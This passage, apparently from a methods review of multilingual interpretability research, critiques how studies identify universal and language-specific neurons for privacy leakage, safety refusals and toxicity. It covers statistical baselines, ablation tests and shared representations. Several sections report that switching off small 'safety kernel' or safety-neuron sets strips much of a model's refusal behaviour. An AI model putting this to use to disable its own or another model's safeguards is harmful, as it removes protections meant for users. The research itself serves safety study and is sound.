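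The tests need correction for the number of neurons, but no further correction for the number of languages. The error rate can be much higher than the 0.001⁶ in the earlier example, which applied to neurons irrelevant in every language. Suppose five languages share 1,000 components that play no role in Bengali. If the tests in those five languages detect all of these components and the Bengali test has a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 of them will wrongly enter the universal set.

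Brain-imaging researchers faced the same problem in conjunction analysis, which looks for areas active in every one of several tasks. Thomas Nichols and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that a common method tested the wrong null hypothesis, namely that an area was active in none of the tasks. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the area is active in at least one task.

The intersections in the privacy and refusal studies correctly require a component to pass in every language. However, the error rate for passing is unknown. For instance, Xie and colleagues select the top 5,000 coordinates, but a ranking would always produce a top 5,000, even if none of them had anything to do with safety.

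A claim that a component is exclusive to one language is harder to support. It requires evidence that the component is involved in that language and evidence that it is *not* involved in the others. A score below the threshold doesn't show that a component is uninvolved, because the score may have narrowly missed the threshold or the data may have been too noisy.

For example, a neuron might matter in 60 of 100 Spanish prompts and 35 of 100 French ones. If these were the only two languages in the dataset, it would count as exclusive to Spanish under the 40% rule. But the 95% confidence interval for French runs from about 26% to 44%, so the neuron clearly matters for some French prompts and may belong in the French set too.

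An equivalence test handles this better. Before looking at the results, researchers choose a level of involvement low enough to treat as none, say 10% of prompts. They count a neuron as absent from French only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below that level. A neuron that matters in none of 100 French prompts passes, since the upper end of its interval is about 3 or 4%. They class the neuron at 35% as undetermined. A neuron counts as exclusive to Spanish only if it passes this test in every other language in the study.

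The remainder and the exclusive set both need more evidence than subtraction provides, because components outside the universal set may have failed the test in only one language, while those inside it have at least passed in every language.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

The simplest baseline treats each language's set as a random draw from all M components. Two sets of sizes a and b then share ab/M components on average. For n sets, the expected intersection is M times the product of the sets' shares of M. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) shows how to calculate how often several random rankings share exactly k of their top neurons, which gives the full distribution as well as the average.

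Six sets of about 2,120 neurons drawn at random from LLaMA 3.1-8B would share about 0.000000005 neurons on average. The observed overlap of 1,754 is obviously not due to such random selection. But almost any result would exceed this baseline, because neurons differ greatly in how active they are and which layer they are in.

A stricter baseline preserves the number of components selected in each layer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used this kind of baseline to compare the attention heads involved in lying with those involved in agreeing with a user's mistakes, shuffling the heads within each layer 10,000 times. The overlap was larger than chance in all eight models tested, with p-values below 0.0001.

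For privacy neurons, drawing the random sets from the same layers as the selected neurons changes the expected overlap more for pairs of languages than for all six. In the extreme case where every selected neuron is in the final layer, two random sets would share about 314 neurons, compared with 10 when they are drawn from the whole model. Six random sets would still share fewer than one on average.

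Neither baseline accounts for general-purpose neurons, which can appear in every set for reasons unrelated to sensitive content. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They selected one set of neurons using recordings with a certain property, such as an angry voice, and another using written descriptions of that property. The two sets overlapped far more than random sets would (p < 10⁻²⁹ for every property and model).

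They then compared matching pairs with mismatched ones. For the speaker's gender, a mismatched pair might combine recordings of women with descriptions of men. Mismatched pairs still overlapped 36 to 74% as much as matching pairs did. Much of the overlap was therefore unrelated to the particular property, but a comparison with random neurons would have counted all of it as meaningful.

The equivalent check for languages is to compare private English questions with both private and non-private Chinese questions. If the English privacy neurons overlap almost as much with the neurons for non-private Chinese questions as with those for private ones, most of the overlap is not specific to privacy.

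A label shuffle extends this idea to the whole procedure. *When* and *what* to shuffle matters, as *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, illustrates. To find the accuracy expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the labels and fitted their models again. For overlap, they only shuffled the order of the features, which is closer to the random-draw baseline. For safety neurons, the more demanding version would work like this:

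1. Pool the harmful and harmless prompts and shuffle their labels, giving each prompt the same new label in every language.
2. Score the components again with the new labels, and select a set for each language by the original rule.
3. Intersect and subtract the sets, and record the size of every class.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the real sizes.

The shuffled sets keep the original layers, activation sizes and prompts, and lose only the connection with harm. This would be a useful test of SCAR, the score that Xie and colleagues use, because SCAR favours coordinates with large activations. Such coordinates could differ greatly between two arbitrary groups of prompts in every language. The kernel in Llama-3.1-8B has about 1,360 coordinates. If shuffled labels typically produced an intersection of 50, this effect would explain very little of the kernel. If they typically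 produced 1,200, there would be little evidence of a safety kernel.

Shuffling the labels in every language at once tests whether the labels matter in any language, so it has the weakness that Nichols and colleagues identified. To test Bengali's contribution, researchers should shuffle only the Bengali labels and keep those of the other five languages intact. The resulting intersection shows how many coordinates that qualify in the other five languages would also pass in Bengali by chance. Researchers can then repeat the test for each of the other languages.

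No shuffle can expose neurons that merely respond to alarming words if the harmless prompts contain no such words.

Dong and colleagues have no harmless prompts to shuffle, but they could swap the answers by asking for Hiroko Sasaki's phone number and scoring neurons by the probability of someone else's number. Neurons that produce digits or begin an answer should often score highly with the wrong number too, while those that help recall Sasaki's own number should not. The universal neurons that remain after this comparison would be much better candidates for a shared memory of private data.

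### A reporting checklist

A study that divides components into universal and language-specific ones should report:

- **Languages:** all the languages tested, including at least one likely to share components with each language for which the study claims exclusive components.
- **Content:** the kinds of sensitive content, the number of prompts for each kind in each language, and separate results for each kind.
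- **Selection:** the exact score and thresholds, and the size of every language-wise set.
- **Overlap:** the size of the union, and the average intersection for every possible number of languages.
- **Detection:** the agreement between two random halves of the prompts in each language, and the universal set and remainders that misses alone would produce.
- **Consistency:** how often each component passes the threshold across examples, including those just below it.
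- **Absence:** the upper limit on an exclusive component's involvement in every other language, with unclear cases in a class of their own.
- **Chance:** the class sizes after shuffling the labels in all languages together, and in one language at a time.
- **Lists:** the selected components themselves, so that other researchers can add languages and recompute the split.

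## Testing the split by switching components off

A component's score shows that it responds or contributes to sensitive content, but not whether the model's behaviour depends on it. To test this, researchers switch off a whole set of components and measure the behaviour again in each language.

### What a correct split predicts

If the split is right, the results should look like this:

| Question asked in | Universal set off | Spanish components off | Japanese components off | Random set of equal size off |
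|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Clear effect | Clear effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Japanese | Clear effect | Little effect | Clear effect | Little effect |
| English | Clear effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Switching off components that handle private data reduces leakage, while switching off those that handle refusals raises the harmful-answer rate because the model refuses less often. A fall in leakage is easier to misread, because general damage to the model also reduces leakage. Such damage is less likely to raise the harmful-answer rate, since harmful answers have to make sense.

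The table is strictly correct only if each language's set is exclusive to that language. If French also uses some of the neurons in the Spanish remainder, switching off that remainder should lower leakage in French too.

The random column is a control, needed because switching off almost any component can do some harm. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compared components linked to grammar with random ones, drawn five times. Switching off the targeted coordinates of the residual stream lowered accuracy on a grammar test, but switching off random coordinates lowered it about as much. Random units inside the attention and feed-forward parts lowered it by less than 1%. A fair control therefore has to match the targeted components in kind as well as number.

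### Leakage without the privacy neurons

Dong and colleagues ran this test on "high-risk" examples, which they define as the 3% with the highest mean reciprocal rank (MRR) in the intact model. These are the MRR values at the final layer, averaged over languages:

| Switched off | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.590 | 0.627 | 0.685 |
| Universal neurons | 0.471 | 0.465 | 0.576 |
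| The language's own specific neurons | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.604 |
| Other languages' specific neurons | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.655 |
| Random neurons | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.634 |

In all three models, switching off the universal neurons has the largest effect, and switching off a language's own specific neurons has a larger effect than switching off those of other languages, as predicted. The results for random neurons in LLaMA 3.2-3B fit the prediction less well. Switching them off lowered MRR by 0.051, which is more than for other languages' specific neurons (0.030) and nearly two thirds as much as for the language's own (0.081).

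Choosing the highest-scoring examples probably exaggerates every drop, because high scores have more room to drop than to rise. The random row is therefore a better baseline than the intact model.

The paper doesn't give the number of random neurons switched off in this experiment, but a second experiment switched off random sets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Averaged over the six languages, switching off 500 random neurons left an MRR of 0.580 in LLaMA 3.1-8B and 0.613 in Qwen, exactly the values in the table. The random sets in those two models therefore probably contained about 500 neurons, which makes them a reasonable control for the specific neurons (about 370 and 330 per language) but too small for the universal ones (1,754 and 1,572).

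In a tougher comparison, switching off 2,000 random neurons lowered the average MRR by 0.046 to 0.049 in the three models. This was less than half the drop from switching off the universal neurons, even though the universal sets were smaller.

Switching off a language's own remainder lowered leakage 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as switching off other languages' remainders. This is some evidence that the remainders contain neurons with a real preference for one or a few languages. If the remainders were just universal neurons that the selection missed in some language, both should have lowered leakage about equally. The evidence would be stronger if the neurons had been tested on new questions, because a neuron selected for its effect on particular Spanish questions will tend to look effective on those same questions.

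The published averages don't show the effects for individual language pairs. For example, we can't tell whether switching off the French neurons affects Spanish more than Japanese, as we would expect if French shares more neurons with Spanish.

Dong and colleagues also measured MRR at earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. MRR at these layers separates the sets of neurons poorly. At layer 27 of Qwen's 28 layers, switching off random neurons cut MRR from 0.172 to 0.044, and switching off universal neurons cut it to 0.039. By the final layer, MRR had almost recovered with the random neurons off, but not with the universal neurons off. The final-layer result deserves the most weight because only that layer gives the model's actual predictions.

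### The effect per neuron

The universal sets are nearly five times as large as the average specific set. Dividing each fall in MRR by the number of neurons reverses the ranking:

| | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from universal neurons | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.109 |
| Per 1,000 neurons | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.076 |
| Fall from own specific neurons | 0.035 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
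| Per 1,000 neurons | 0.095 | 0.309 | 0.269 |

Per neuron, the language-specific sets have 1.4 times the effect of the universal set in LLaMA 3.1-8B, 3.0 times in Qwen and 3.5 times in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The universal neurons' larger total effect could be because there are more of them, so it is not good evidence that a typical universal neuron matters more.

It would also be hasty to conclude that the specific neurons matter more, because the effects of neurons need not add up. This is partly due to the measure, reciprocal rank. Suppose that switching off either of two groups of neurons doubles the rank of the correct token. Switching off the first group moves the token from rank 1 to rank 2, so its reciprocal rank falls by 0.5. Switching off the second group as well moves it from rank 2 to rank 4, so its reciprocal rank falls by only 0.25. The groups are equally important, but whichever is switched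 off second seems half as effective. A large set contains many neurons that come second in this sense, which lowers its average effect per neuron.

Neurons can also be redundant. If either of two neurons is enough to produce a digit, switching off only one has no effect, while switching off both has a large effect. This favors the large set, which is more likely to contain both.

Dong and colleagues' figures show that the effects of the two sets overlap. Their defence switches off the universal neurons together with the language's own specific ones, and it lowered average MRR by about 0.14 in LLaMA 3.1-8B, 0.19 in Qwen and 0.15 in LLaMA 3.2-3B. The falls from switching off each set alone add up to 0.15, 0.26 and 0.19. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, switching off either set after the other lowers MRR by about a further 0.06 per 1,000 neurons, so the difference between the sets disappears. In Qwen, the specific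 neurons still have the larger added effect, at roughly 0.09 per 1,000 against 0.06 for the universal ones.

Chen and colleagues built the same division into a formula when they compared 20 models in 2025. For a language ℓ, with PPL for perplexity, the importance of the shared neurons is

Imp = (ΔPPL_shared / number of shared neurons) / (ΔPPL_remainder / number of neurons in the remainder of ℓ).

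A value above 1 means that a shared neuron contributes more than a neuron in the remainder. The value tended to rise from one generation of a model family to the next. Switching off random sets of equal size barely changed perplexity. The division is safer here than for the privacy neurons because the shared sets and the remainders were similar in size, each roughly 0.3% of all neurons. For the MRR falls from Dong and colleagues, the formula gives 0.71, 0.33 and 0.28.

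### Comparing sets of similar size

Comparing sets of about equal size is better than dividing. Wang and colleagues did this, more or less by accident, on XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, 9.85% of the feed-forward neurons were active in all ten languages and 10.30% in only some of them. The accuracies below are averages over the nine languages with published results.

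| Switched off | Share of neurons | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 46.7% |
| Active in all languages | 9.85% | 9.3% |
| Active in some languages | 10.30% | 46.2% |
| Active in one language | 3.12% | 46.4% |
| Random | 15% | 46.3% |

Set size cannot explain this difference. The result was the same in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, where accuracy fell from 48.0% to 5.2% with the all-language neurons switched off and rose slightly, to 48.9%, with the partly shared ones switched off.

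The role of the all-language neurons is less clear. Guessing among three answers would give about 33%, so a model at 9.3% has probably stopped giving any of the three properly. Switching off these neurons seems to break the model's ability to respond at all. These neurons also have the strongest effects. In English, on a different task, the effect of a single all-language neuron, towards or away from the right answer, ranged from −0.94 to 1.85, compared with −0.16 to 0.22 for partly shared neurons. A random set of the same size is a weak control because it contains far fewer neurons with such strong effects. A fairer control would use neurons with similarly large effects that are not active in every language, if enough exist.

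In the same study, switching off a random 5% of neurons cut Russian accuracy on a question-answering task from 30.6% to 0.8%, while switching off the partly shared neurons, 13.2% of the total, cut it only to 25.4%. Random sets are drawn from all the neurons, including the all-language ones, so they can have a larger effect than a selected set, as they did in LLaMA 3.2-3B.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed individual parameters instead of neurons. They set to zero the 1% of parameters that mattered most across languages and, in separate tests, the 1% that mattered most specifically for English, Chinese or French. Without the shared parameters, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Removing language-specific parameters did limited damage,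 mostly to the matching language.

Both studies support the idea that models depend heavily on shared components. But these components may be general-purpose, so a test of privacy or safety neurons also has to show that switching them off leaves harmless abilities intact.

### Refusals without the safety neurons

In separate tests, Xie and colleagues switched off the safety kernel (their universal set) and each language's full set of safety coordinates. They measured the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail, a multilingual collection of harmful requests, and averaged it over the six languages used to find the kernel.

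| Switched off | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random set, matched to the kernel | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Safety kernel | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Each language's full set | 76.8% | 76.4% |

The kernel has about a fifth to a quarter as many coordinates as a full set but produces 87% of the full set's effect in Qwen3-8B and 90% in Llama-3.1-8B. The random sets have the same number of coordinates as the kernel, spread the same way over the weight matrices. These results are the strongest evidence so far that a universal set has a larger effect than its size would suggest.

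The remainders may account for more than the missing 10 to 13%. Both models end up between 69% and 77% whichever set is switched off, which looks like a ceiling. Once a model has mostly stopped refusing, switching off more coordinates can't change much. The published results don't show whether the remainders have a large effect on their own.

The averages also hide large swings in individual languages. Xie and colleagues compared the full sets with random sets of the same size. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random sets raised the harmful-answer rate in Korean from 30.5% to 41.0% and lowered it in Bengali from 65.7% to 46.0%. The full Bengali set raised the Bengali rate by 14.9 points, less than the 19.7 points by which the random set lowered it. One random draw is therefore not enough to tell how much of the Bengali effect in this model comes from the selected coordinates. There is little such doubt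 about English, where the full set raised the rate from 9.8% to 69.5%.

*Who Transfers Safety?* got a much weaker result with sets that each language shares with English. Its text calls the effect of switching them off "comparable" to that of the full sets, but its own figures disagree:

| Model and test | Rise without full sets (with English) | Rise without shared sets (without English) | Ratio |
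|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 25.9 points | 9.5 points | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 32.6 points | 11.9 points | 36% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 36.8 points | 6.4 points | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MultiJail | 36.0 points | 5.7 points | 16% |

The ratios are only approximate because the first column includes English and the second does not, so an unusually large increase in English could have raised the first average. The two averages for the intact models are consistent with a set of seven languages, including English. Even if the harmful-answer rate in English rose to 100% when the full set was off, the shared sets would still fall clearly short of the full effect in the other languages. They would account for at most 21 to 23% of it in Llama, and in Qwen for at most 53% on MultiJail and 70% on AdvBench-x.

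The shared neurons matter, since switching off random sets of equal size raised the rate by no more than 1.4 points. But these numbers don't support the study's division, which attributes "the core safety refusal logic" to the shared neurons and only surface features of language to the rest. Much of the effect seems to require neurons that a language does not share with English, or both groups acting together.

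The results may differ from those for the safety kernel because these neurons are in self-attention and the kernel is in the feed-forward blocks. The strength of the intervention could also explain the difference. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the full attention sets brought the harmful-answer rate to only 41 to 52%, well below the apparent ceiling in the feed-forward study, so there was more room for the excluded neurons to show an effect.

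### Defining specificity by what the model needs

All the studies above select components first and then switch them off as a check. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) instead defines a set of neurons as specific to a language if switching it off harms performance in that language more than in the others.

They find candidates by tracing each prediction backwards through the model and assigning every neuron a share of the responsibility, called relevance. They then look for neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a few examples with extreme values. Finally, they switch off the candidates and compute a score called LangSpec-F1. If Δ is the fall in accuracy in the target language, Δ′ the largest fall in any other language and S the original accuracy in the target language, then

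precision = Δ / (Δ + Δ′), recall = Δ / S,

and the score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In LLaMA2-7B, switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2% to 22.3%, so Δ is 14.9 points. The largest drop in any other language was 10.6 points, in English. Precision is 14.9 / 25.5, or 0.58, recall is 14.9 / 37.2, or 0.40, and the score is 0.47.

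| Set switched off | CRANE | LAPE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Neurons that LAPE selects by how often they are active do worse than randomly chosen neurons in all three languages. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites this result as evidence that a neuron's preference for a language does not make it necessary for that language. The result is a strong reason to doubt methods that identify language-specific components from activation alone.

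CRANE's results are more mixed than the paper suggests. Le and Li write that their method beats random sets of neurons in every setting, but the Chinese neurons score about half as much as random ones. Switching off the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese (3.8 points) more than Chinese (1.6 points). One reason may be that the model had little ability to lose on the Chinese test. It scored 34.7% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

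The ranking also changes with the task, so the same set of neurons can look specific on one test and unspecific on another. On free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded, the Chinese neurons scored 0.46 and the Vietnamese neurons 0.13.

Even the best result shows only a preference for one language, because switching off the Vietnamese neurons also removes about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English. Le and Li accept this and call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive". That description would suit many neurons in a remainder better than "language-specific".

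### Limits of intervening on language neurons

Two studies from 2025 tried to make use of language neurons, with little success. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in languages such as Hindi and Urdu by replacing the activations of language neurons with values typical of the language, or by training only those neurons. Neither approach brought consistent gains. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons also help with the task itself, and that replacing their activations destroys this contribution.

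They also question whether setting a neuron to zero really switches it off. Zeroing language neurons greatly raised perplexity, meaning the models became much worse at predicting text, but it lowered XNLI accuracy by at most 1.6 points. On question answering, the effect depended on how the neurons were selected. Zeroing neurons found with LAPE lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by 4 to 30 points, while zeroing those found with a different activation rule lowered it by at most 3. A rise in perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how much a set of neurons matters for a task.

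Setting a neuron's activation to zero can remove too much. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on ordinary Spanish questions and 2.3 on private ones. Setting it to zero removes both the 0.3 that might concern private data and the 2.0 that later layers depend on. Setting it to 2.0 would remove only the difference. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) does something similar, replacing some neurons' activations with their average in another language. For privacy neurons, the average over harmless questions in the same language would be the natural choice. If leakage fell as much with this gentler method as with zero, it would be much harder to attribute the drop to general damage.

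Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tried to stop models from answering in the wrong language by setting language neurons to the values they usually take for the right language. They report an average improvement of only 0.83%, but the effect varied widely. In BLOOMZ, wrong-language answers fell from 72% to 25% on one Japanese test, while Indonesian summaries got worse. The intervention also changed the content of the answers. In Llama 3, it changed the language of 16% of the Japanese answers, but it brought 19% closer in meaning to the reference answer and moved 18% further away. If language neurons also carry content, switching off a "Spanish" neuron can reduce leakage in Spanish by damaging the content, the language or both.

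### The missing test

None of these studies compares switching off a remainder alone with switching off an equally large part of the universal set. Dong and colleagues switched off the remainders alone, but compared them with universal sets nearly five times as large. The two safety studies report results only for the full and shared sets.

The closest result concerns general language processing. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* switched off the neurons found for each language, except those common to all languages. Performance was almost the same as with the full sets switched off, so the remaining neurons were enough to produce nearly the whole effect. The safety kernel might lead one to expect the opposite. However, the sets were not matched in size, and the neurons were not specific to sensitive content.

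For privacy neurons, the data needed for a proper test already exist. In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the Spanish remainder has 365 neurons. Researchers could compare it with:

- 365 of the 1,754 universal neurons, with the same number from each layer
- 365 neurons from outside all the language-wise sets, again matched by layer and, if possible, by typical activation.

They would repeat both draws perhaps 20 times to see how much the results vary by chance, and each time ask private and harmless questions in all six languages. None of these questions should have been used to select the neurons.

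If switching off the remainder lowers leakage in Spanish as much as switching off the universal draws does, but hardly lowers it in the other languages, that would be good evidence for separate Spanish components. If it lowers leakage about equally in several languages, many of the remainder's neurons are probably shared ones that narrowly missed the threshold somewhere. If it lowers leakage no more than switching off neurons from outside the sets, the label "Spanish privacy neuron" is unsupported, even if the neurons scored highly.

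## What the split shows about shared representations

If the same components turn up in every language, the model may represent the sensitive content once, whatever the language. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that a model first processes private data in a "shared conceptual space" and adapts it to the language of the question only in the final layers.

The conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The selected components are really involved in every language.
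2. What they do concerns the sensitive content, not something more general such as writing digits.
3. They do the same thing in every language.
4. The model holds the content itself in one form, which every language uses.

Selecting the same components repeatedly can show that they are involved, and comparing against harmless texts can show that their role is tied to the sensitive content. But a list of components doesn't show what each one writes into the residual stream, so it can't establish that they do the same thing in every language or that the model uses a single representation of that content.

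### Leakage layer by layer

Dong and colleagues looked for the shared space with the logit lens, which reads predictions from an earlier layer as if it were the last. It multiplies the residual-stream vector h at that layer by the model's output matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = hWᵀ + b,

where b is a constant for each token and z is each token's score. Ranking the tokens by these scores gives a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for each layer.

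They also computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for the same question in English and in another language. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The layer numbers below are approximate.

| | LLaMA 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 28 |
| Leakage begins | 14 | 22 | 15 |
| Similarity between languages peaks | 15 | 22 | 15 |
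| English and other languages diverge | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| MRR one layer before the end | 0.520 | 0.172 | 0.546 |
| MRR at the last layer | 0.590 | 0.627 | 0.685 |

In all three models, leakage begins at about the layer where the languages' representations are most similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. This is consistent with a shared space, but each part of the evidence has a weakness.

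A cosine of 0.7 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The vectors (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) share only their first coordinate, and that is enough to give them a cosine of 9/13, or 0.69. The six versions of a question all have the same form, which alone could account for the common part. A useful baseline would compare an English question about Hiroko Sasaki with a Chinese question about someone else. If the cosine were still about 0.7, we could infer little about Sasaki's data from the similarity.

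The logit lens also detects a fact only when it is in a form that the output matrix can decode. If a Chinese question about a job leads the model to something close to the English word "developer" in its middle layers, the correct Chinese token would rank low and the fact would seem absent. Dong and colleagues describe the shared space as both language-independent and English-like, but the rank of the correct token cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Tracking the English word during Chinese questions would help to separate them.

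The late divergence may partly come from how the examples were chosen. One group contained the 3% of examples with the highest final MRR when the question was in English, and English came out ahead. The other contained the 3% with the highest final MRR in other languages, and those languages pulled ahead in the last layers. Selecting on the final score makes some gap at the end almost inevitable. Choosing the examples with one wording of the question and measuring MRR with another would reduce this effect.

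The match between similarity and leakage in Qwen is also less striking than it sounds, because MRR is only 0.005 at layer 22 and gains nearly three quarters of its final value in the last layer.

### Universal neurons in the final layers

A large proportion of both the universal and the language-specific neurons lie in the final layers. Dong and colleagues say that this supports their layer-by-layer analysis. The position of the language-specific neurons fits the idea that they adapt the answer to a language. But that idea doesn't explain why so many universal neurons are also in the final layers. If languages share private information in the middle layers, one might expect the universal neurons to be there instead.

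The selection rule is a likely explanation. To be selected, a neuron has to matter in 40% or 50% of a language's prompts, which cover thousands of different people. A neuron that helps the model recall Sasaki's job might matter only for Sasaki and a few others, and so would not be selected, while one that helps write the answer could matter for nearly everyone. The procedure therefore favours neurons involved in output, regardless of where the model stores the facts.

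So the universal neurons are not evidence for a shared space in the middle layers, but activation patching could test for one more directly. Researchers copy an activation from a model's run on one prompt and insert it into the model's run on another. They could copy the middle-layer vector from a Chinese question about the job of Sasaki, a videographer, into an English question about the job of Ashok Ma, a software developer. If the model then answered "videographer" in English, its later layers must be able to use the Chinese vector much as they use an English one. If it answered "videographer" in Chinese, the vector would carry the language as well as the fact. If it still answered "software developer", either the fact is not in that vector or the later layers cannot use it across languages.

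### The same neurons can do different things

Even a perfect list of universal neurons would not show whether the languages use them in the same way. Suppose two neurons have the value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). On a private question in English, their activations are 3 and 1, so they add (3, 1) to the residual stream. In Korean, their activations are 1 and 3, so they add (1, 3). The two languages use the same neurons, but the cosine similarity between the results is only 0.6.

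Two languages can also share a representation without sharing neurons. Suppose English uses two neurons with the value vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), while Korean uses two others with the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). If every activation is 1, each pair outputs (2, 0) in total, so later layers receive the same vector for both languages. Shared neurons are thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared representation.

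A single neuron can also have several unrelated functions. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such a neuron might score highly on English private questions because they resemble dialogue, and on Korean ones because they are in Korean, so it would fall in the intersection and be counted as universal.

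Sparse-autoencoder features are meant to reduce this problem, but they don't eliminate it. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the features for different grammatical concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was 40.6%, probably because many languages express both in one word, such as the French "il".

### Different features can write in the same direction

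In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar compare sets of features in two ways. Jaccard overlap counts how many features are identical. The second measure, decoder cosine, uses the direction that each feature writes into the residual stream. For every feature in set A, it takes the highest cosine with any feature in set B, then averages these values:

DecCos(A, B) = (1 / |A|) × Σ max cos(a, b), with the sum over a in A and the maximum over b in B.

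Feature overlap and decoder similarity can differ widely. In the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the features that predict a harmful answer in Hindi and the features that identify a text as Hindi have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.090 but a decoder cosine of 0.570, so the two sets contain mostly different features but have similar decoder directions.

This example compares two kinds of feature within one language, so it doesn't show that two languages use different features for the same thing. The published figures for pairs of languages suggest a simpler explanation, that features shared by both languages raise the decoder cosine because each has a cosine of 1 with itself. If two sets of five features have m in common, their Jaccard overlap is m / (10 − m), and the shared features contribute m/5 to the decoder cosine. Because the published values are averages over several layers, they give a range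 for that contribution.

| Sets compared | Jaccard overlap | Decoder cosine | Part from identical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi harm and Hindi language, Qwen, late layers | 0.090 | 0.570 | 0.09–0.17 |
| Arabic and Russian harm, Qwen, late layers | 0.515 | 0.684 | 0.52–0.68 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese harmless, Qwen, late layers | 0.598 | 0.752 | 0.60–0.75 |
| German and Chinese harmless, Gemma, middle layers | 0.429 | 0.616 | 0.43–0.60 |
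| Hindi and Indonesian harmless, Llama, late layers | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.14–0.25 |

In the four comparisons between languages, identical features could account for almost the entire cosine, so counting them may miss less of what languages share than the Hindi example suggests. One exception is layer 19 of Qwen, where three of the five harm features are identical for Vietnamese and Chinese (a Jaccard overlap of 0.428). These three contribute 0.6 to a decoder cosine of 0.809, so the other two must have an average cosine of about 0.5.

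Harm features that write in nearly the same direction as features for Hindi are hardly independent of language. Switching off the harm features made Qwen and Llama use less Hindi in their answers, while Gemma, where the cosine between the two directions was only 0.041, kept answering in Hindi.

### Sharing and safety signals at different depths

Upadhyaya and Sikdar divided each model into early, middle and late thirds. For each of eight languages, they then found the layer where features best predicted harmful answers and the layer where they best predicted harmless ones. Across three models, 45 of these 48 peak layers were in the late third. But in Llama and Gemma, the languages shared most features in the middle third. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that methods for transferring safety between languages should account for this difference when choosing a layer.

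Qwen is an exception to this pattern because its languages share most in the late third of its layers. The similarity that Dong and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-7B also peaked in the late third, at layer 22 of 28, while in the two Llama models it peaked near the middle. Two studies with different measures and content found that Qwen's languages converge later than Llama's, so "middle layers" is too general a description of where sharing takes place.

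A high overlap in the middle layers doesn't necessarily mean that languages share a concept of harm. The method picks five features at every layer, even where none of them predicts the answer well. All the questions are about technology and translated from the same originals, so features for particular topics could be in the top five for every language. Comparing questions on the same topic, some answered harmfully and some not, would help rule this out.

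The kinds of features that languages share also depend on the model. In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, languages share more of the features that predict harmless answers, which include refusals. In Gemma, they share more of the features that predict harmful answers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that refusal should be harder to transfer between languages in Llama and Qwen, because harmless features there are more tied to language. This conflicts with their own measurements, in which the highest decoder cosine between two languages in late layers is 0.275 for harmless features and 0.166 for harmful features in Llama, and 0.752 and 0.684 in Qwen.

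### Toxic text in 13 languages

Toxicity gives a more direct view of what a model recognises, because the model only has to read a text and need not answer a request. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba looked for toxicity features in two Qwen3 models in 13 languages, with 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts for each. A feature fires on a text if it is active at any token. Its score is the difference between two rates:

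Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean).

A feature that fires on 80% of toxic texts and 10% of clean ones scores 0.7. The team took the ten highest-scoring features in each language and measured the Jaccard overlap between languages. Overlap was highest in the middle layers, and European languages shared more features with each other than with distant languages. Overlap was somewhat higher in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

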